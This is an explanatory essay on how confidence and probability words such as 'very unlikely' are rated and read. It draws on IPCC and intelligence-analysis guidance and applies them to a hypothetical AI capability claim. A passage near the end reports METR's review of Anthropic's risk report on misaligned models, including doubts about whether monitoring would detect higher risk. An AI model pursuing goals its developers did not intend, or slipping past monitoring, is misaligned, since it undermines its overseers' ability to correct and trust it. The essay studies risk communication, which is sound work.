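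### Whether the IPCC is changing its guidance

The IPCC shows little sign of replacing the 2010 note for its seventh assessment. In *Background material*, a briefing for an IPCC workshop in February, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) still refer to the note when they explain confidence statements. They see room for "supplementary guidance" on particular kinds of evidence, but the IPCC has not endorsed their document. In March, governments discussed a review of the panel's principles and procedures but left the review itself to future sessions. Uncertainty language is not among the twelve topics that the panel's elected scientific leadership had given priority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026).

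According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), the authors assessing physical climate science submitted rough drafts of their chapters on 6 February, so a new scale would now reach them partway through their work.

The most concrete proposal for change is in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a 2026 preprint by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Michael Mastrandrea. It covers only studies of what past climate policies achieved. The researchers write that the present framework often produces confidence statements based on expert judgement instead of a transparent process that others could repeat, and they want authors to start from systematic reviews of the research.

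Medicine has a framework of this kind, GRADE, which Skea and colleagues describe as complementary to the IPCC's. Reviewers who use it look for five weaknesses in a body of evidence: bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and selective publication of results. Evidence is indirect when the studies measured something other than what the reader wants to know, such as a drug's effect on patients younger than the doctor's own. The evidence on Model M is indirect too, because the tester measured one setup and the claim covers all of them.

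### How the separation works in practice

In a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released, the National Intelligence University reviewed how analysts use confidence levels and called their application "muddled". Earlier uses support that description. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts used confidence for margins of error in figures such as Soviet production statistics. In 1984, an intelligence committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched likelihood terms to ranges of probability. The flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq gave levels of confidence without explaining them.

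The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term, so each agency worked out its own criteria. Most adopted the same three levels and emphasised the quality of their sources. Some also considered how many assumptions they had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore report "moderate confidence" in the same judgement for different reasons.

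After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements in the most important products. The ban in the 2015 directive came from this instruction. Cardillo defined confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgement, mainly reflecting trust in the sources. But someone with more conviction that a statement is true would normally give it a higher probability, so this definition doesn't clearly separate confidence from likelihood. The university's paper found that the new rule did not end the confusion, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". It set out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or change nothing.

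Climate scientists have had similar trouble. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood examined the wording of IPCC special reports and interviewed some of their authors. He noted criticism that authors had applied the IPCC's framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that it remained unclear how the framework's three scales differed (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood).

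Kause and colleagues surveyed experts from several disciplines for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). The experts' confidence depended more on how good they thought the evidence was than on how much scientists agreed, although the IPCC's framework includes both. They gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". They therefore used confidence to adjust the likelihood instead of treating the two separately, and only partly followed the guidance's probability ranges.

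Widening the range is sensible if it goes both ways, because low confidence means the figure could be too high as well as too low. If the manager hears "11%, low confidence" and treats it as 20% to be safe, the manager counts the tester's doubt about elicitation twice, since the 11% already includes that doubt through the detection probability.

### What a confidence rating could measure

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill have tried to define precisely how the IPCC's confidence and likelihood ratings relate. Harris explains their model and argues against it in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*. The model starts with all the probability distributions that an IPCC report's authors consider possible for some quantity. The authors sort these into tiers, from the most plausible to those the research more or less rules out. At a modest level of confidence, they use only the top tier,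 and at higher levels they add the lower tiers one at a time. At each level, they report a probability range from the lowest to the highest value that any included distribution gives.

In an example about warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the top tier contains two distributions. One gives almost no chance of warming above 6°C, and the other gives just under 10%. Together they support a reported range of 0 to 10%, or "very unlikely", with medium confidence. High confidence would require adding three more distributions from the second tier, which could only widen the range or leave it unchanged. The same question can thus have several correct answers, which generally become less precise as confidence increases.

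The tester can apply this model to the prior and the detection probability:

| What the tester includes | Range for Model M | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A prior of 30% and a detection probability of 70% | 11% | Low |
| The same prior, with detection probabilities from 40% to 90% | 4–20% | Medium |
| Priors from 10% to 50%, with detection probabilities from 40% to 90% | 1–38% | High |

Under a decision rule that Hill developed separately, people should demand more confidence when the stakes are higher. A manager choosing how to label Model M in an internal catalogue could use the 11%, but a manager deciding on safeguards against a serious danger should look at the wider ranges, both of which cross the 17% cut-off.

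Harris objects that Helgeson, Bradley and Hill never say what kind of probability they mean. If each distribution describes a real chance in the world, then confidence could be the authors' probability that the correct distribution is in the set. This interpretation is coherent, but it doesn't fit climate science, where the distributions differ mostly because researchers have incomplete knowledge. The distributions could instead represent degrees of belief that the evidence permits. But climate scientists have worked out very few distributions that combine all the evidence, and nobody has a principled way to rank one above another. The model's inventors also describe confidence as the weight of evidence behind a probability. Harris replies that if every distribution uses all the available evidence, the weight is the same for each.

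The practical part of this objection is weaker for Model M, since the tester can calculate a likelihood for any prior and detection probability in seconds. The rest still applies. No rule makes a prior of 30% more plausible than one of 50%, and every range in the table is based on the same ten failures. The ranges are useful because they show how much the answer depends on the tester's assumptions. But the tester shouldn't present "high confidence" in the last row as a sign of good evidence, since it is high only because the range is so wide.

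The likelihoods are also hard to interpret. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that IPCC authors calculate them in incompatible ways. Some come from classical statistics, which measures how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true, and others from Bayesian statistics, which gives the probability of the hypothesis. Sometimes the authors mix the two. For example, one Bayesian study estimated the warming caused by people up to 2010–2019 at 0.89–1.17°C, and one classical study estimated it at 0.92–1.30°C. The IPCC chose 0.8–1.3°C, which covered the ranges from these and a third study, and called it "likely".

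Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to some method whose scores behave like probabilities. This helps the IPCC compare studies that use different methods, but makes it harder to work out what the number means in practice. Model M's tester also has figures from different methods. The 26% upper limit on the model's success rate is classical, and the 11% is Bayesian. The tester needs to say which kind each figure is, because only the 11% belongs in a calculation of expected harm.

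In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser separate three things that people mean by confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate. The last is especially useful to a manager choosing between deciding now and paying for another test.

Suppose the tester could install some software that the paper relied on and watch Model M work for a day. That wouldn't be long enough to finish, but it would show whether the model gets much further. There is about one chance in five that the result would raise the likelihood to 40%, and otherwise it would fall to 4%. These figures are consistent with today's estimate:

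> 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% ≈ 11%

The possible new estimates must average 11%, because a tester who expected a higher average should already have raised the present estimate. If the manager would lose $2 million by adding safeguards needlessly and $10 million by wrongly leaving them out, the cut-off for adding them is 17%. Without the test, the manager would leave them out, at an expected loss of $1.1 million. With the test, the manager would add them if the likelihood rose to 40% and leave them out if it fell to 4%. That would reduce the expected loss to about $560,000, so the test is worth buying for less than about $540,000.

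If every feasible test would leave the likelihood between 9% and 13%, none would change the manager's decision, so the manager should not pay for any of them. The 11% deserves low confidence in the first case and high confidence in the second, even though "very unlikely" describes both equally well.

This way of rating confidence can mislead. Looking at the covered coin from earlier would move the chance of heads from 50% to 0 or 100%, even though the reasoning behind the 50% is sound. Conversely, an estimate can seem stable only because nobody has thought of a good test. The tester should therefore name the test that could move the estimate and say how much it would cost and how long it would take.

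### Rating Model M

By the British criteria, the information base for the claim about Model M is weak. The record of ten failures is reliable, but it covers only one setup. The tester has not run that setup on a model known to have the capability, and no outside team has repeated the test.

The analytical rigour is better. The claim is definite, the tester wrote down the prior before the test, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The 70% detection probability is the weak point because it is one team's guess. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussing them. If the tester's colleagues did this for the detection probability and their answers ran from 40% to 90%, the manager would learn more than from a single agreed figure. A rating of moderate seems fair for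 this criterion.

Complexity and volatility, taken together, also deserve a moderate rating. The subject is complex because the number of possible setups is enormous and small changes in tools can have large effects. It is less volatile because the claim covers only today's elicitation, so later inventions can't make it false. However, a manager who relies on the statement in six months will also need to ask about elicitation that didn't exist when the tester wrote it.

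Two moderate ratings and a weak information base could be combined into an overall rating of moderate confidence, which American analysts seem to choose by default. Low confidence is the better rating, because analyzing the ten failures more carefully can't reveal what an untried setup would do. The estimate would also change easily. It would rise above the manager's cut-off if the detection probability were 40%, and a second setup with unrelated weaknesses has about an 8% chance of revealing the capability, which would settle the question.

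The tester can put the rating and the reason for it together:

> We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on ten attempts with one setup. We have not checked how often that setup succeeds with models known to have the capability. That check could move the estimate to about 20% or to about 4%.

The last sentence is the most useful because it gives the manager something to order, whereas a rating of "low confidence" alone would only give the manager a reason to worry.

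### "Almost certainly", with low confidence

The university's paper gives two examples with imaginary countries. It is plausible to say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but "nonsensical" to say "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence. If this is right, likelihood and confidence are not independent, and some combinations of the two should never appear.

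There is a good argument against pairing a very high likelihood with low confidence. Suppose the only evidence of an invasion comes from an informant whom the analysts half trust. If they have no other reason to expect an invasion, their doubt about the informant should keep the likelihood well below 95%. An analyst who writes "almost certainly" and then reports low confidence has apparently left that doubt out of the likelihood.

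An extreme likelihood also can't be very unstable on average, in Friedman and Zeckhauser's last sense, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible new ones. An estimate of 97% has at most a 6% chance of falling to 50%, and even that requires it to rise to 100% the rest of the time. An estimate of 50%, by contrast, could be certain to move to 0% or 100% after a single decisive test. A 6% chance of a large fall may still matter when the stakes are high enough, so even here "nonsensical" is slightly too strong.

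The argument fails when the confidence rating covers only part of what supports the likelihood. For example, an old, small model that can barely write a coherent paragraph almost certainly can't reproduce a research paper, but there is no test evidence because nobody has ever asked it to. A tester who rates only the test evidence has to report low confidence, while one who follows ODNI and counts understanding of the topic can report high confidence. The university's example is nonsensical only if confidence covers everything that supports the likelihood, and ODNI has never clearly said that it does.

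In the 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iran, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran would not have enough plutonium for a weapon until about 2015. They gave no likelihood term, so the reader has to guess whether "will not" means a probability of 85% or 99%. The sentence would still pass today's ban on combining confidence and likelihood ratings, because it gives only the confidence rating.

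The estimate's box on language explained that high confidence could come from high-quality information or from the nature of the issue. The nature of the issue probably supported confidence in the plutonium judgment, since a country needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Nothing similar limits Model M, because a user could devise a better setup in an afternoon, without warning.

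The agencies used "moderate confidence" and "very unlikely" in the same sentence about late 2009, their earliest date for Iran to have enough enriched uranium. It isn't clear whether the moderate confidence applies to the date, to the "very unlikely" or to both, and ODNI now forbids this sort of sentence. The pairing makes sense, because analysts can have middling evidence about a country's centrifuges and still think that everything would have to go right for it to succeed so soon. A reader could learn more from the agencies' disagreement over dates than from the word "moderate". The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have enough uranium before 2013, while the other agencies gave a range of 2010 to 2015.

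METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report comes closer to the combination that the university's paper rejects. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

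The two statements are compatible because they are about different things. METR agreed about the risk mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model with bad goals can't cause a catastrophe if it lacks the ability. METR could therefore have fairly good grounds for thinking the risk low even with poor grounds for thinking the models well aligned. When one finding depends on another, the IPCC's guidance likewise recommends rating certainty in the cause and the effect separately.

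Rating confidence separately also shows how long the judgement is likely to last. An assurance that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about July 2026 is a poor guide to the risk from later models. The judgement would count as high volatility under the British criteria.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only the public version could not make that correction, and should have been less confident in the monitoring than the published evidence seemed to justify.

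## How readers interpret the words

Model M's tester uses "very unlikely" to mean 11%. If the manager reads it as 33%, which is above the 17% cut-off from the earlier example, the manager will add safeguards, at an expected loss of about $1.8 million (an 89% chance of wasting $2 million). Leaving them out would have had an expected loss of $1.1 million. The misreading therefore costs about $700,000 on average, even if the two agree about all of the evidence.

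When psychologists asked people what "very unlikely" meant in sentences from an IPCC report, the median answer was 33%.

### Terms drift towards the middle of the scale

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. One sentence, for example, called an abrupt change in a major ocean circulation "very unlikely" this century. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

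One group saw only the words. A second group could click a button to see the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The table below pools the first two groups and, separately, the last two.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
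|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Readers strayed much further from the IPCC's ranges at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Their median for "very likely" was 4 points below the IPCC's range for that term, while their median for "very unlikely" was 23 points above its range. When the terms were shown without numbers, "very unlikely" had the same median as "unlikely". This is a problem for claims that a model lacks a capability, because they rely on the low terms.

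The wording of the sentences may partly explain the high numbers. The researchers made four of the six sentences with low-probability terms by replacing "likely" with "unlikely", and some became double negatives, such as a statement that cyclones are unlikely not to become more intense. A reader who lost track of the negatives could easily give a high number. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

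The table of definitions helped only a little. Among readers who had it, 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of those who didn't. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. Readers who saw the narrower numerical ranges gave "very unlikely" a typical spread of 12 points, compared with 20 points for those who saw the IPCC's own. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences between readers.

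A later study repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and putting numbers in the sentence doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even with the numbers, fewer than half of the estimates for each term matched the IPCC's guidelines.

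Putting numbers in the sentence also made readers' interpretations of the terms more similar across languages, which helps because translators can't be sure that "unlikely" has an exact equivalent. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from person to person.

### Words, numbers or both

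Two experiments tested other scales. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used the ranges from ODNI's directive and showed 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. Each of its 1,202 Canadian and American participants read one invented forecast, either that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or that half would die. The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell within the official range.

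| What readers saw | Wintle and colleagues, American scale | Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale |
|---|---|---|
| Words, no definitions | 59% | No such group |
| Words, definitions on a separate page | 64% | 40% |
| Words with the range in the sentence | 82% | 69% |
| The range without the words | No such group | 69% |

Both studies support Budescu's main finding, and Wintle's team is independent of his. Separate definitions help so little partly because many people don't look at them. Only 47% of Wintle's readers with a link to the table ever clicked on it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Another group could see the range by hovering over the term, and did barely better than the group with the link.

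Failure to consult the scale only partly explains why readers misinterpret the terms. All of Mandel and Irwin's participants saw the scale before they read the forecast, and about half looked at it again. The second look helped people who had only words in the forecast, but they still did worse than people who had numbers. Some participants saw a version of the scale that listed the terms in order without numbers, and their best estimates were not detectably worse than those of participants who had the full scale. Agencies therefore probably gain little by printing a table of definitions at the front of a report, at least with readers who are new to the scale.

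Among readers who saw only words in the forecast, the median readings of "unlikely" and "likely" were almost the same, at about 50%. This was largely because 37% of them answered within a point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw numbers alone. About one in ten also gave 50% as both the lowest and the highest value that the analyst could have meant. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people can't easily turn probability words into numbers, and found no sign that they were worse at arithmetic. When they excluded everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians for both terms moved into NATO's ranges.

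The wording of the forecast may have encouraged these answers. "Half" of the civilians were forecast to survive or die, and readers without a probability range saw no other quantity, so some may have repeated it. The gap between words and numbers remained when the researchers excluded the answers near 50%, but a forecast without "half" would have been a better test.

Mandel and Irwin recommend dropping the words, since numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together. They also warn that readers can mistake the range in "unlikely (10–40%)", which defines the word, for the analyst's uncertainty about this particular forecast. For Model M, the manager could misread "very unlikely (5–20%)" this way with little harm, because the tester's likelihood ran from 4 to 20% across a reasonable range of detection probabilities. If better testing had narrowed that to 9–13%, the same misreading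 would make the estimate look much less certain than it was.

Analysts may resist attaching numbers to verbal terms. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its terms between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Members worried at first that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but later got used to them. This account comes from the person who promoted the change. It shows that a unit can make such a change, but not how readers responded.

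### Whether low terms are always read too high

Budescu's results suggest that readers take every low term to mean a higher probability than intended, but Wintle's results partly contradict this. Wintle's readers gave "unlikely" an average of 29% in the intelligence sentences and 22% on its own. Both are below 32.5%, the midpoint of the American range, so these readers took the word to mean a slightly lower probability than ODNI intends. They did take "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than intended.

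The two sets of results are consistent if readers have their own rough meaning for each term and the official scales depart from it by different amounts. The IPCC's "very unlikely" stops at 10%, well below what many people mean by it. The American range of 5 to 20% is closer to ordinary usage. Whether readers take a low term to mean a higher probability than intended therefore depends on the scale as well as the reader, and this misreading is most likely with the most extreme terms.

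Wintle's readers also disagreed more about low terms than high ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice at attaching numbers to the low terms because they pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't. A tester might therefore get more consistent readings by writing that Model M is "very likely" to lack the capability than by writing that it is "very unlikely" to have it, though the study didn't compare such pairs.

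### Scales built from readers' own usage

If official definitions clash with ordinary meanings, an organisation could change the definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, using data from the 24-country study. They started with the numbers that about 340 Americans gave for four terms shown without a sentence. For each term, they plotted how many people chose each number, which produced one curve for "very unlikely" and another for "unlikely". They put the boundary between the two terms where the curves crossed, because a number at that point was equally likely to belong to either. A second method did the same with curves that also included each person's lowest and highest values.

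Both methods set "very unlikely" at 0 to 15% and "unlikely" at 15 to 40 or 45%. The researchers then checked the new ranges against how British and Australian readers had interpreted the IPCC sentences. The IPCC's ranges matched 25 to 27% of the readers' best estimates, while the new ranges matched 41 to 50%. If anything, this understates the improvement, because the readers had access to the IPCC's table and had never seen the new ranges. The team reports a similar advantage in a second study, which built a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and checked it with 27 British ones.

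On such a scale, Model M's 11% would be "very unlikely", as it is on the American scale but not on the IPCC's. That is a reason to prefer the American term for readers who won't see any numbers. But about half of readers' interpretations still fell outside the best of the new ranges. No set of boundaries can fit every reader's interpretation, because readers disagree, and wide ranges match more interpretations partly because they are less precise.

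Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* presents a much larger dataset of such disagreements. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz in which they put numbers on phrases and judged which of two phrases meant a higher probability, making over 150,000 judgements in total. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. "Realistic possibility" had the highest variance of all the phrases.

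If Model M's likelihood were 40%, a tester using the British yardstick would have to describe it with this phrase, which the quiz-takers agreed on least. They chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the public, but Mandel and Irwin had already singled out the phrase as especially vague.

More than half of the quiz-takers' estimates were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. Few people seem to have distinguished 11% from 10%, so the tester loses little by writing "about 10%".

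Researchers also disagree about how consistently each reader interprets these words. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that each person keeps to much the same meaning but differs from other people, while other studies found that one person's meaning can shift with the context. If the reviews are right, a tester could learn over years of working with a manager what that manager takes "unlikely" to mean, but could not learn this about each reader of a public report.

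### What "unlikely" draws attention to

Readers can take two phrases to mean the same probability and still make different decisions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a study in which Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a patient called Marianne should try a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" the treatment would help advised her to try it, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%. Among people who got the probability as a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

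Probability phrases differ in what Teigen calls directionality. A positive phrase, such as "a chance" or "possible", draws attention to the event happening, while a negative one, such as "unlikely" or "doubtful", draws attention to it not happening. Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence that ends in "because". If the sentence says that a tennis player has "a chance" of winning, people write about the player's skill. If it says that it is "uncertain" whether the player will win, they write about the opponent's skill.

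"It is unlikely that Model M can reproduce the paper" and "there is a chance that Model M can reproduce the paper" are both fair descriptions of 11%. The first prompts the manager to think of the ten failures, and the second of setups that nobody has tried. The second makes safeguards sound more sensible, so a developer that wanted to avoid their expense could choose the first without saying anything false.

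"A small chance" is less clear. Teigen notes that "chance" points towards the event while "small" points away from it, so readers may think of reasons on both sides. Moving the adjective to the end, as in "the chance is small", probably makes the phrase more negative, though he offers this only as an informal observation.

Numbers are more neutral than words. When people completed a sentence about a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it. But some readers want to know what the writer would do, and they learn less about that from a number. Teigen cites an experiment on investment forecasts in which people found "unlikely" clearer than a 25% chance.

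Readers can also infer from the choice of direction whether an estimate has risen or fallen. People who raise an estimate from 30% to 60% tend to describe the result as "probable", while people who lower one from 90% to 60% tend to call it "not certain". Model M's 11% came down from a prior of 30%, so a tester would naturally call the capability "unlikely". If the prior had been 2% and a promising partial result had raised it to 11%, the tester might have written that there was "now a chance". A manager who notices the difference learns which way the estimate moved, but could give that too much weight, since the safeguards depend on the 11% alone.

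Direction also affects how readers combine reports. When two financial analysts both call a gain "rather likely", people conclude that it is more likely than either analyst thinks. When both use a negative phrase, people conclude that it is less likely than either thinks. If two testers each call Model M's success "unlikely", a manager may likewise infer a lower probability than either meant. That inference would be reasonable if the testers used two setups with unrelated weaknesses, but a mistake if both were describing the same ten failures.

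In some earlier experiments, including one of Mandel's, people distinguished high-probability terms from low-probability ones better when a sentence was about something positive, such as success, than when it was about something negative. Mandel and Irwin expected the same for civilians surviving and dying, but found no such effect. They point out that survival and death described the same outcome in their study, while the earlier experiments compared different outcomes, so the results don't strictly conflict.

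### Severe outcomes and alarming words

People tend to interpret a term as a higher probability when it describes a worse outcome. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) lists three studies that found this after allowing for how common the outcomes were, including one by Harris and Corner and one by Bonnefon and Villejoubert. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study, readers took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common in the experiment.

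One possible reason readers depart from the scale is that they think the writer is being polite. Doctors may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often correct for this. A manager who reads that a model is "unlikely" to be able to help make a biological weapon might suspect the tester of softening bad news in the same way, and assume a higher probability than the scale gives for that word. If the tester used the word as defined in the scale, this correction would introduce an error.

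People also attach higher numbers to a term when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be both severe and rare, so the two effects would oppose each other, and these experiments don't show which would be stronger. For Model M, the severity effect may be weak, since reproducing a research paper harms nobody by itself.

Readers can take "high risk" and "low risk" to mean much higher probabilities than the writer intends. Teigen describes a proposed medical scale on which any risk above 1% is "high" and only a risk below 0.01% is "low", but students and even doctors take a "high risk" to be about 40 to 50% and a "low risk" to be 5 to 10%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such terms, found that "rare" averaged 10%. When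 Anthropic rates a danger as "very low but not negligible", some readers may therefore imagine a chance of several per cent, which the phrase does not rule out.

### When "unlikely" means "never"

Some experiments suggest that readers take "unlikely" to mean a much lower probability than any official scale assigns it. Teigen and his colleagues showed people a range of possible results, such as exam grades, and asked which result would be "unlikely" or "improbable". People most often picked one that had never occurred rather than one that a few students had obtained. Psychologists call this the extremity effect.

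Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes*, tested whether numbers would remove it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* sets out how the four formats compared:

- With "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)", people leaned towards outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it.
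- With "20% chance", they did not, though most of their answers fell below the correct one.
- With "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about evenly above and below it.

The first part of a combined phrase therefore seems to influence readers most. An earlier conference paper, *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?*, also found the preference for extreme values, but highlighting particular outcomes did not affect it.

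This is compatible with readers taking "very unlikely" to mean 33%, because those readers were asked for a number to match the word, whereas these participants were asked for an example of something the word describes. A result that has never happened is a good example of something unlikely, and it is literally correct on the IPCC's scale, where "unlikely" starts at 0%. The effect also occurs with other terms: Juanchich et al. found that people most often picked the smallest or largest value when asked what was certain or possible.

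The finding also doesn't apply directly to Model M, because the experiments used outcomes that vary in amount and the claim about Model M is either true or false. It would apply more naturally to a statement such as "Model M is unlikely to complete tasks longer than ten hours", which a reader might take to mean that the model never completes such tasks when the tester only meant that it seldom does.

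Readers may blame a forecaster who used a low-probability term if the event then happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, compared how much credibility forecasters lost in such cases when they had used words, single numbers, ranges, or words with numbers. Credibility consistently suffered least when the forecaster had used only numbers, either single or in a range. In a study of flood forecasts that Teigen cites, the direction of a phrase (whether it draws attention to the event happening or not happening) predicted how surprised people were, and how wrong they thought the forecast was, better than the probability did.

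A well-calibrated tester who gives each of 100 models an 11% chance of having a capability should expect about 11 of them to have it. Readers who remember the estimate as "very unlikely" rather than "11%" may see those 11 cases as blunders instead of expected exceptions. If testers know this, they have a reason to avoid low-probability terms even when the evidence supports them, and to write "we cannot rule out" instead.

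### Language models as readers

People increasingly use language models to summarise long documents, so a model may read the tester's report before the manager does. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They repeated each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

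On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other terms. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

Models gave higher numbers than people for both positive terms and negative ones such as "unlikely". The extra shift for negative terms averaged 2.1 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when models had to explain their answers. These results are more modest than the systematic upward bias for negative terms that the abstract describes, and Petridis and colleagues call the difference "suggestive rather than established". It is also small compared with the 21-point spread among Wintle's human readers.

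If the upward shift is real, a person reading a model's "unlikely" will infer a lower probability than the model would assign to the word, while a model reading a tester's "unlikely" will assign it a higher probability than the tester would.

The researchers also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama3-8B, it was more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. If one summary turns "11%" into a word and a second turns the word back into a number, the result could therefore be close to 11% with a strong model but far from it with a weak one.

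Asking for explanations usually made each model's answers more consistent, but sometimes caused mistakes. When GPT-OSS-20B had to explain what "almost certain" meant, it sometimes estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing and gave the term a probability of 1%.

The study tested the words on their own, with a single wording for each kind of question and no official scale, so it doesn't show how a model would read a report that defined its terms. Context could matter a good deal. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and others, who found that models give the same term a higher number when it goes with a statement they already rate as true, and that this bias was much larger in models than in people. A model that has learned in training that AI systems can reproduce research papers might therefore read "very unlikely" in "Model M is very unlikely to be able to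 reproduce the paper" as a higher probability than the tester intended.

### From climate and security to AI capabilities

None of these experiments used a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do, but their broadest findings probably apply to such statements. Readers disagreed about what the terms meant, and did better when the sentence included numbers, for both climate science and intelligence analysis, in 17 languages and on three scales.

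The percentages are much less likely to apply to the manager. Most participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, while the manager has a decision to make and can ask the tester what "very unlikely" means. Professional experience may help less than one might hope, since Kent's colleagues disagreed about a phrase they had all approved, and climate experts only partly follow the IPCC's ranges.

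Some readers have strong opinions about AI, which could also affect how they interpret the terms. A manager who already thinks the model is dangerous might read "unlikely" as a higher probability than a colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Budescu's first experiment found no consistent link between people's attitudes to climate change and their readings of the terms, but his later work linked those readings to ideology and beliefs about the climate. Wintle's readers gave much the same best estimates for intelligence forecasts whatever their politics.

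Readers can also more easily misunderstand what is unlikely when the claim is about capability. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" higher numbers in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot nights than in one about a precise rise in sea level, perhaps because they had to decide what counted as extreme. Readers have even more to decide with "can reproduce the paper" unless the tester defines it. And a reader who gives a number for "very unlikely to be able to reproduce the paper" may be estimating how often Model M would succeed instead of how likely it is to have the capability.

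A developer could test this cheaply by showing the statement about Model M to a few dozen managers, with the probability in words for some and in numbers for others. It should ask them how likely the model is to have the capability and what its success rate would be, and then whether they would add the safeguards. Without the question about success rates, a manager who had misunderstood the claim could still give the right number.

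## Writing the statement so that it survives summary

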